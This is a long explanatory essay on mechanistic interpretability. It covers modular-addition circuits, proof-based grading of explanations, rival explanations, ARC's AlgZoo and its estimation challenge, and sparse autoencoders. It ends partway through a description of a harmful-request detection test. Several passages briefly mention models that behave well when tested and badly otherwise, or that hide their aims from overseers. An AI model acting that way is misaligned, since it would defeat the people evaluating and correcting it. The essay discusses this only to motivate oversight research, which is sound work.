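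Each frequency in a network works like one of these divisions. It narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in the group at every frequency. This works even for a prime modulus such as 113, which can't be split into the smaller factors that the exact theorem requires. McCracken and colleagues showed that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found the predicted neurons in networks of one to four layers.

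Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared clock and pizza networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds of network, the inputs to the neurons formed a filled disc of midpoints. In a clock network, they would lie on the edge of a circle if the network added angles before its neurons, as Zhong and colleagues described. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two kinds could hardly be told apart by which pairs of inputs activated their neurons most. The researchers concluded that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice.

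The formula that Nanda and colleagues found for the scores still holds after this result, but the explanation of where the multiplication happens changes. When a neuron adds two waves and replaces negative values with zero, its output already contains products of the waves, so attention does not need to multiply anything.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks without attention. Each neuron's contribution to the scores includes errors that depend on its angle, and most of these errors cancel when the neurons cover all angles evenly. For an idealised case with perfectly balanced neurons that square their inputs, the researchers proved that the scores have a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at double each input. For 3 + 8 with a modulus of 23, the true peak is at 11 and the false ones are at 6 and 16.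 The idealisation is close to the real networks, which kept perfect accuracy when the researchers switched their neurons to squaring after training.

He et al. call their account a "full mechanistic interpretation", but some questions remain open. McCracken et al. do not know why the number of frequencies is about half the modulus in the simplest networks but only a handful in networks with trainable input coordinates or more layers. They also do not know how many neurons each frequency needs.

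### Measuring an explanation with a proof

None of these tests gives a single measure of how much of a network's behaviour an explanation covers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed turning the explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some value (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). They used 151 small transformers that each received four numbers from 0 to 63 and returned the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. Their attention gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and they then copied the most heavily weighted number to the output.

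One can prove a network's accuracy without understanding it by running all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. An explanation allows shortcuts. For these networks, the researchers proved that if the answer is right for certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right for the more varied inputs related to them. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about four million times fewer operations. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. The researchers devised 102 proof strategies, including these four:

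| Proof strategy | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers together and check the parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Do the same with a cheaper approximation of the attention weights | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. A short proof can give a high guarantee only if the explanation captures most of what matters. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher when the explanation fitted the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity. Another method, surprise accounting, combines the two into a single count of bits.

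Guarantees become loose because small unexplained errors add up. Suppose an approximation leaves 100 errors of size 1. If their signs are random, the total will typically be around 10. But a proof has to cover the worst case, which is 100 unless someone can show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues met this problem when they approximated several sets of attention weights separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. For modular addition, Yip and colleagues could prove only upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the integration error, depending on the frequency, although the actual error was 3% to 5%.

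Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If they are right, proofs about large networks will be either very long or very weak, even when the explanation is good. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of guarantees.

### Several explanations for one network

Another difficulty is that more than one explanation can pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with networks that compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The outputs are the same, but the steps differ. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" is true, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both false.

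Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It was small enough for them to try every circuit, which is infeasible for large networks because circuit search is computationally hard. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000.

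The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out their steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because it left fewer neurons idle. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found, in the last few layers alone, 3,209 circuits that worked equally well.

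These totals probably make the problem look worse than it is. They count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A wrong explanation is much less likely to fit the modular addition network by accident, because that network has 12,769 inputs and 113 possible answers. But even there, the clock formula fitted the scores well without showing that the neurons were receiving midpoints.

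One reply is that having several correct explanations may be harmless. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that people who want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different quantities but make the same predictions. Explanations can also differ only in level of detail. For example, a network can carry out numerical integration in its neurons and follow the approximate remainder theorem as a whole. Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases by comparing only explanations with the same purpose and kind of simplification.

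Rival explanations are harmless as long as people use them only for predictions they share. Both XOR algorithms correctly predicted the effects of the researchers' changes to the neurons. They could still give different predictions for inputs or activations outside the tests, and an engineer who relied on the wrong one there might not find out until the network failed.

Researchers could also make the tests stricter. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should lose to an entirely different one just because it uses one more neuron. They would rather require an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, and that faithfulness to a network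 is well defined. The XOR results do not refute this view, since they show only that current tests cannot single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over from tiny networks to large language models, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why.

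## Finding the second-largest number: a 432-parameter network that resists explanation

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might have to settle for estimates of a network's typical behaviour instead of proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has made such estimates its main project. The test cases in ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, are networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They tried hard to understand one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

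Size alone can't explain the failure, because the modular addition networks were much larger. Those networks contained regular waves that gave researchers a pattern to work from. ARC also has a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation.

### An explanation as an estimate of accuracy

The 432-parameter network is a recurrent network, which reads a list one number at a time and updates the same neurons after each number. For a list x₀, …, xₙ₋₁, it computes

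h₀ = 0
hₜ₊₁ = max(0, W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ), for t = 0, …, n − 1
scores = W_oh hₙ

Here hₜ holds the activations of all d neurons after the first t numbers. The three W's are tables of weights, with d² weights between the neurons, d from the input and nd to the output. With d = 16 neurons and n = 10 numbers, that makes 256 + 16 + 160 = 432 weights. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. The numbers in each list come independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

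For ARC, explaining why such a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, which is one deduced from the weights rather than generalised from sampled outputs. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, before any analysis, one could guess that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time.

ARC grades these estimates in two ways. The more practical one compares an estimate's error with the error of random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, running it on 10,000 random lists typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, without requiring any understanding of how the network works.

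The other way is surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. A yes-or-no check that could easily have gone either way adds one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ adds about 11. Any surprise left in the network's true accuracy, given the estimate, adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. An explanation that relies on more coincidences than training could have produced has probably missed a common cause behind some of them.

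### The ten-parameter network

ARC's smallest network for this task has two neurons and reads two numbers. It has to give the position of the smaller number, which is the second-largest of the two.

ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the input weights were exactly 1 and −1, which leaves every output unchanged. After the first number, one neuron holds x₀ if it is positive, and the other holds its size if it is negative. The researchers also built an ideal version by hand, in which all the other weights are 1 or −1 too. After the second number, its neurons hold

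max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁)

The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the second minus the first. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0 and the scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 is. This version is right for every pair of different numbers.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are less tidy. If x₀ is positive, its neurons end up holding

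max(0, x₁ − px₀) and max(0, qx₀ − x₁)

where p is at most 1 and q is at least 1. Suppose we plot every pair of inputs as a point on a plane, with x₀ across and x₁ up. The first neuron is active above the line x₁ = px₀, and the second is active below the line x₁ = qx₀. Both are active in the wedge between these lines, which contains the diagonal x₀ = x₁. The same thing happens for negative x₀ with the other two hidden weights, so the plane has six wedges in all.

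Within each wedge, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are fixed positive numbers. This difference should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In the four outer wedges, it always has the right sign. For example, above the line x₁ = qx₀, only the first neuron is active, and it raises the score of the first position. This is correct because x₁ is always larger there.

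Mistakes are possible only in the two wedges that contain the diagonal. There the network changes its answer at the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, when it should do so at x₀ = x₁. The two coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹), which tilts the line away from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong in the thin slivers between the two lines. There is one sliver on each side of the origin, so together they take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. A pair of normal inputs is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the predicted error rate is

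1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. It took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision.

The surprise accounting goes as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four hidden weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 |
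| That the coefficients in the two diagonal wedges agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The estimate is nearly exact, so the accuracy adds almost no surprise. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to tune the coefficients in the diagonal wedges to be almost equal. But 36 bits should be enough, because the four comparisons in the outer wedges follow from the sizes of the hidden weights, which ARC had already checked.

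This analysis checks each region separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially as a network reads more numbers. For long lists, the checks would require far more bits than the weights contain. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC used approximate symmetries to cover many regions at once. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure of it. They also used what they learned to build by hand a version that is 99.99% accurate.

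### Five neurons out of sixteen

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. When a new number x arrives, they update approximately as follows:

neuron 2 becomes neuron 2 + neuron 4
neuron 4 becomes max(0, x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

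Neuron 2 therefore holds the previous record, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beat it. For the list 1, 3, 2, neuron 2 goes through the values 0, 1, 3 and neuron 4 through 1, 2, 0. Their sum is the running maximum: 1, 3, 3. (The record starts at zero, so negative numbers never set one.)

Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do almost the same, but neuron 6 leaves the second most recent number out of the maximum and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent. This helps the network find the second-largest number, because the maximum drops to that number if the one left out was the largest, and otherwise stays the same. After 1, 3, 2, neuron 7 holds 3 − 2 = 1. Neuron 6 leaves out the 3 and holds 2 − 2 = 0, so together they show that the 3 was the largest number and that the next largest is 2.

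ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate. But the hand-built network has 22 neurons, while the trained one has only 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built version. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complex ones, and most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections. These findings aren't enough to deduce that the trained network is 95.3% accurate rather than, say, 85%, so they don't amount to an explanation by ARC's standard.

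Readers who commented on the release got somewhat further. One found that the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another replaced every number except the two largest with zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that it makes mistakes because the smaller numbers interfere. The same reader found that removing almost any neuron lowered the accuracy sharply, and that the network seemed to encode its answer differently depending on which of the two largest numbers came first.

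Someone replied to ask this reader to turn the analysis into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader then worked out a linear formula for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. Each formula takes as given which neurons are active at each step and covers only lists in which the other eight numbers are zero, so the formulas don't predict accuracy on ordinary lists.

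ARC set a formal challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the method has to work on average across copies of the network with noise added to their weights. The challenge appears to still be open. In May 2026, ARC described producing good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

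### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants to beat sampling because some failures are too rare for sampling to find in practice. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

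The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that knowledge of a network's structure always makes it possible to do at least as well as sampling. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate of its average output with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator that can achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance

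in about the same time, if it receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be at most a fixed multiple of the network's own length, and the estimator must be mechanistic. As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring good estimates on average across many randomly chosen questions about the network.

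The argument for the principle is that a departure from what we would expect by chance must have a reason. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and returns 1 for 49% of inputs, when a simple calculation predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the cause is structural, such as two parts of the circuit sharing an input, the explanation can include that structure. The cause could also be luck. For instance, perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their combinations happen to give 1. The explanation can then include the fact that only those ten bits matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

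ARC acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Its working rule is never to assume that a network's unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already observed. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a rough calculation suggests that its average output is 0, and it returns 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would put it at 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it would keep the estimate of 0 for the million or so untested inputs. This is a poor estimate for most networks, but the rule is meant for networks that might behave well whenever someone tests them and badly otherwise.

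### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, opened a competition to estimate the average activations of untrained multi-layer perceptrons from their random weights. ARC hopes to solve this simpler problem first and then adapt the methods to each step of training. Entrants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. The score was the squared error in the final layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used (counted as at least 10%), so lower was better.

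ARC's method for random networks is cumulant propagation. It starts with statistics of the inputs and calculates the same statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. The simplest version tracks only the average of each neuron. More accurate versions add the covariance of each pair of neurons, then third-order statistics that describe how far the activity departs from a normal distribution. The method works best for wide networks, and its errors build up with depth.

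Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, one strong entrant, skibidi toilet (2026), describes running each network on 66,048 inputs. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and only the input's direction needs sampling. The method uses directions spread so evenly that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree five, which random directions would only approximate.

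This entry also used some deduction. It calculated the exact averages in the first layer and the exact variances going into the second, and corrected the samples to match. But about 94% of its computing went into passing most of the chosen inputs through the network. Its expected score was 1.07 × 10⁻⁷. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by another entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), used a similar set of inputs and reports a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, which is 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling.

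Methods that avoided sampling did much worse. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an estimator that carries statistics through all 32 layers, using some rules learned from other networks. It scored 1.95 × 10⁻⁶, worse than random sampling. The published entries don't settle which method works best, however. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey written with the help of a language model, notes that the organisers removed two implausibly accurate entries from the top of the public leaderboard. The entry that then led scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Its author had not published the method, though it used about as much computation as the entries with chosen inputs.

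The networks' shape strongly affected these results. In a reply to the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* (2026), jamesrahenry compared a basic deductive method with random sampling that used the same amount of computation. The table shows the deductive method's error divided by the sampling error, so deduction had the lower error wherever the number is below 1.

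| Layers | 64 neurons wide | 256 neurons wide | 1,024 neurons wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

The two methods were about equal on the Phase 1 networks, so better-chosen samples could win. For Phase 2, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This worked for at least one entrant. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a version of cumulant propagation that ranked about tenth in September 2026 and scored roughly 200 times better than plain sampling. It was not purely deductive, because it included constants fitted to eight public networks. Several entries were more accurate and used less compute, and 504aldo did not know how they worked.

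These scores come from the public leaderboard before Phase 2 closed on 17 October. Under AIcrowd's rules, the final ranking is based on a rerun with unseen networks. ARC set aside separate prizes for algorithmic ideas, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

Phase 2 supports the matching sampling principle for wide random networks, but it provides little evidence about the 432-parameter network. Random weights contain no learned algorithm, so a method can do well on them by assuming that neurons behave roughly as chance would predict, but training produces structure that breaks this assumption.

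### Explanations for an algorithm to read

ARC imagines fully explaining a large network in a formal language. It does not expect people to be able to read the explanation, which could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate quantities such as the probability that the model does something catastrophic. *AlgZoo* describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

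This approach is compatible with Suzuki and Wang's theorem because it doesn't require explanations to be short. People would get a number they could act on, but no account of the model that they could check. In ARC's main proposals, the estimator doesn't have to check the explanation either. ARC argues that this is acceptable if the whole procedure is guaranteed to give estimates that are accurate on average across training runs. People would then have to trust the proof of that guarantee.

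Someone must also find the explanation, and the finished weights may not be enough to do so. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can tell apart two of the same size that always give the same outputs. ARC points out that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. It therefore plans to record each new piece of structure as it appears during training, using an algorithm whose running time is proportional to that of training. If the two took equally long, the total computation would double.

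The full plan is to turn this record into an explanation, use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that estimate. Much of this does not exist yet. ARC has no general way to identify or record structure, and does not fully understand even one non-trivial example. It says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

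Scrambling is a worst case. Nanda and colleagues recovered an algorithm from finished weights, so ordinary training can leave structure that people can find. ARC wants a method that would still work if a model had hidden its aims, and for that purpose a few readable networks are not enough evidence.

### Whether the standard is too strict

ARC's standard for understanding is stricter than the one people usually apply. A mechanic can understand an engine without being able to calculate from its blueprint how often it will break down. ARC's analysis of five neurons partly meets Sharkey and colleagues' practical definition of understanding, since it led to a network that is 99% accurate. It seems wrong to say the researchers understand nothing about the 432-parameter network just because they can't derive its accuracy.

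ARC's standard also leaves out things that people usually want from an explanation. It measures how well someone can predict the network's overall behaviour from its weights, which only partly overlaps with understanding the network. A method could estimate accuracy well without showing what the network does with a particular list.

ARC replies that language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so fully understanding a language model would require understanding how it does this. Being unable to explain a network with 432 parameters is therefore a bad sign for anyone who hopes to explain one with billions. The argument is not conclusive, because the small network has to fit its method into 16 neurons, and a large one might solve the task in a cleaner way. But a large model also does many other things, and a complete explanation would have to cover them all.

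A rough explanation is often enough to improve a network or find its main algorithm, but explaining rare failures takes much more precision, even in the ten-parameter network. An explanation that treated the coefficients in that network's diagonal wedges as equal would be short, readable and correct for 99.99% of inputs. But it would wrongly imply that the network never makes a mistake, because all its errors come from a difference of 1 part in 2,048 between those coefficients.

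## Sparse autoencoders: dividing a language model into features

ARC could not account for a network with 432 parameters, and large language models have billions. Many researchers have therefore tried a different kind of explanation, which divides a model's activations into pieces with recognisable meanings. For several years from 2023, their main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An SAE describes what the model represents at one point in its processing, but not how the model arrived at those features or what it does with them next.

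### More features than neurons

Single neurons seemed to be poor units of analysis because so many were polysemantic. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Most researchers attributed this to superposition and designed SAEs to undo it. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that they misread the evidence.

The superposition hypothesis treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Two activations can store three features if the directions are spread evenly, 120° apart:

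A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose feature B is present with a strength of 2, so the activations are (−1, 1.73). To read a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adds the results. This gives −1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. Replacing the negative readings with zero leaves only B, at the right strength.

The scheme gives wrong readings when features occur together. If A and B are both present with a strength of 2, the activations are (1, 1.73), and the readings for A and B are 1 each, half what they should be. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent most of the time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) saw this in tiny networks that had to store five features in two activations. The network stored only two features when all five were usually present,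 but it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

Large models have room for far more features. In a space of 4,096 activations, two random directions typically overlap by only 1/64. If 300 features of equal strength are present, their overlaps add random noise of about √300/64, or 0.27, to the reading of any other feature, which is small compared with a true reading of 1. With 10,000 features present, the noise would be about 1.6, larger than the true reading.

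### The encoder, the dictionary and the penalty

An SAE receives a list of activations, x, and tries to reproduce it in two steps:

f = max(0, Wx + b)
x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The first step is the encoder, which calculates how strongly each of m features is present. The directions d₁ to dₘ make up the dictionary, and m is usually many times larger than the number of activations. The second step adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant c, to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise the average of this loss over many examples:

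L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. Each direction has length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

Suppose the activations are (−1, 2), and use the dictionary A, B, C from above with c = 0 and λ = 0.5. Feature B alone, at 2.23, gives a reconstruction of about (−1.12, 1.93). The squared error is 0.018 and the penalty is 1.116, so the loss is about 1.13. Using A at 0.15 and B at 2.31 reconstructs the activations exactly, but the penalty is 1.23. Because training minimizes the loss, it favors the first description, which is simpler but slightly wrong. Reducing B to 1.98 lowers the loss further, to 1.07, so this penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Some later designs avoid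 that by counting the active features instead of adding up their strengths, or by keeping a fixed number of the strongest.

An SAE's features come without labels, so researchers name each one by reading the texts that activate it most. To do this for millions of features, they have a language model write the descriptions, then test whether a model can use each description to predict the feature's activation on other texts. The average score can mislead, because an SAE could fill most of its dictionary with features for rare word pairs, which are easy to describe, and rely on a few unreadable features that are active almost everywhere to reconstruct the model's activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind point out this problem and recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

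### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, far smaller than any version of Claude. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

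*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, all from one point in the middle of the model. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, though the SAE had trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude answered questions about itself by claiming to be the bridge. Changing behaviour by adding a pattern to the activations is called steering. The result is evidence that the feature affects what the model does.

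A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Its features included one for phrases about human imperfection and another for rising prices.

These results made a strong case that large models contain readable structure, but they did not show that the dictionaries were complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in a dictionary of 34 million entries. About 65% of those entries were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads).

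### What the dictionaries leave out

One measure of the remainder is the share of variance the reconstruction leaves unexplained, which is the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their average. Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries each explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Variance is hard to interpret because a small error in an important direction can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. A more direct test is to replace the model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue from there. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares the resulting increase in loss with the increase from setting all those activations to zero. Suppose a model normally has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 with the activations at zero and to 2.18 with the reconstruction.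 The SAE then recovers 98.2% of the loss.

Gao and colleagues reported that figure for their GPT-4 dictionary, but it makes the dictionary look better than it is. Setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly that nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison. So they also estimated how much training a model would need to reach the same loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. The dictionary may therefore capture mostly what GPT-4 has in common with much weaker models and miss part of what makes it better.

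Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Studying a circuit would require SAEs at several layers, which could lower performance further. Bushnaq thinks many people outside the field missed the problem because papers plotted losses on an ordinary scale. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same size as one from 4.5 to 5.0, but it is much worse because the last improvements in loss take the most training. Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 study, broadly agreed. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now works at Google DeepMind, accepted the general point but noted that the right curve for converting losses into computing power is hard to find.

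*SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compared each SAE reconstruction of activations in GPT-2 small, an early language model, with a random point at the same distance from the real activations. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions two to four and a half times as much as the random point did. SAE errors therefore tend to fall in directions that affect the model's predictions more than random ones do.

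Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied the errors in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found that a fixed linear formula, applied to the original activations, could predict about half of the error and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same texts poorly as smaller ones did. The researchers suggest that the predictable half of the error contains features the dictionary has not learned. The other half seemed to contain fewer such features, and SAEs trained on it did worse, but it accounted for a share of the damage to the model's predictions proportional to its size. A larger dictionary should reduce the first half, but it is less clear that it would reduce the second.

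Google DeepMind's researchers have also found that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. Some of the error is therefore meaningful content, so an auditor who reads only the features could miss something the model represents.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Larger dictionaries also split features found in smaller ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one feature for base64. A larger one had three, one responding mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. For Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became eleven in the largest.

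The sparsity penalty helps explain why. Suppose a model represents a poodle with a general dog direction and a separate poodle direction, at right angles and each with a strength of 1. A dictionary that contains these two directions describes the poodle with a total strength of 2. A larger dictionary has room for a combined entry that points halfway between them and gives the same activations at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The combined entry has a lower penalty and no extra error, so training favors it even though the model uses two directions.

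The general dog feature might then stay inactive for poodles. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this effect "feature absorption". They found a feature that seemed to mark words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", because a feature specific to that word activated instead. Someone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter. Smith and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design that trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together, have substantially reduced absorption.

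Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether large dictionaries consist of the smallest units and found that they do not. When they trained another SAE on the directions in a dictionary, many of them split into other features. An "Einstein" feature, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. When they moved features from a large dictionary into a small one, some replaced existing entries and others added information that the small dictionary had missed.

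Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting values, and found that 30% of the features matched in one set of large dictionaries (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem in their XOR networks, where many explanations passed the same tests. A dictionary can be useful even if it is one of several possible descriptions, but then there is no single answer to how many features the model has or whether a particular concept is one of them.

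### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

A partial dictionary might still be good enough for practical work. In early 2025, Smith and colleagues tested this by trying to detect whether a user's message to Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, had a harmful purpose. Anyone could score the results without reference to interpretability.

The researchers compared SAEs with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, and a linear probe does this by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. They expected linear probes to do better on familiar data, since a probe learns from labelled examples and an SAE does not. They thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

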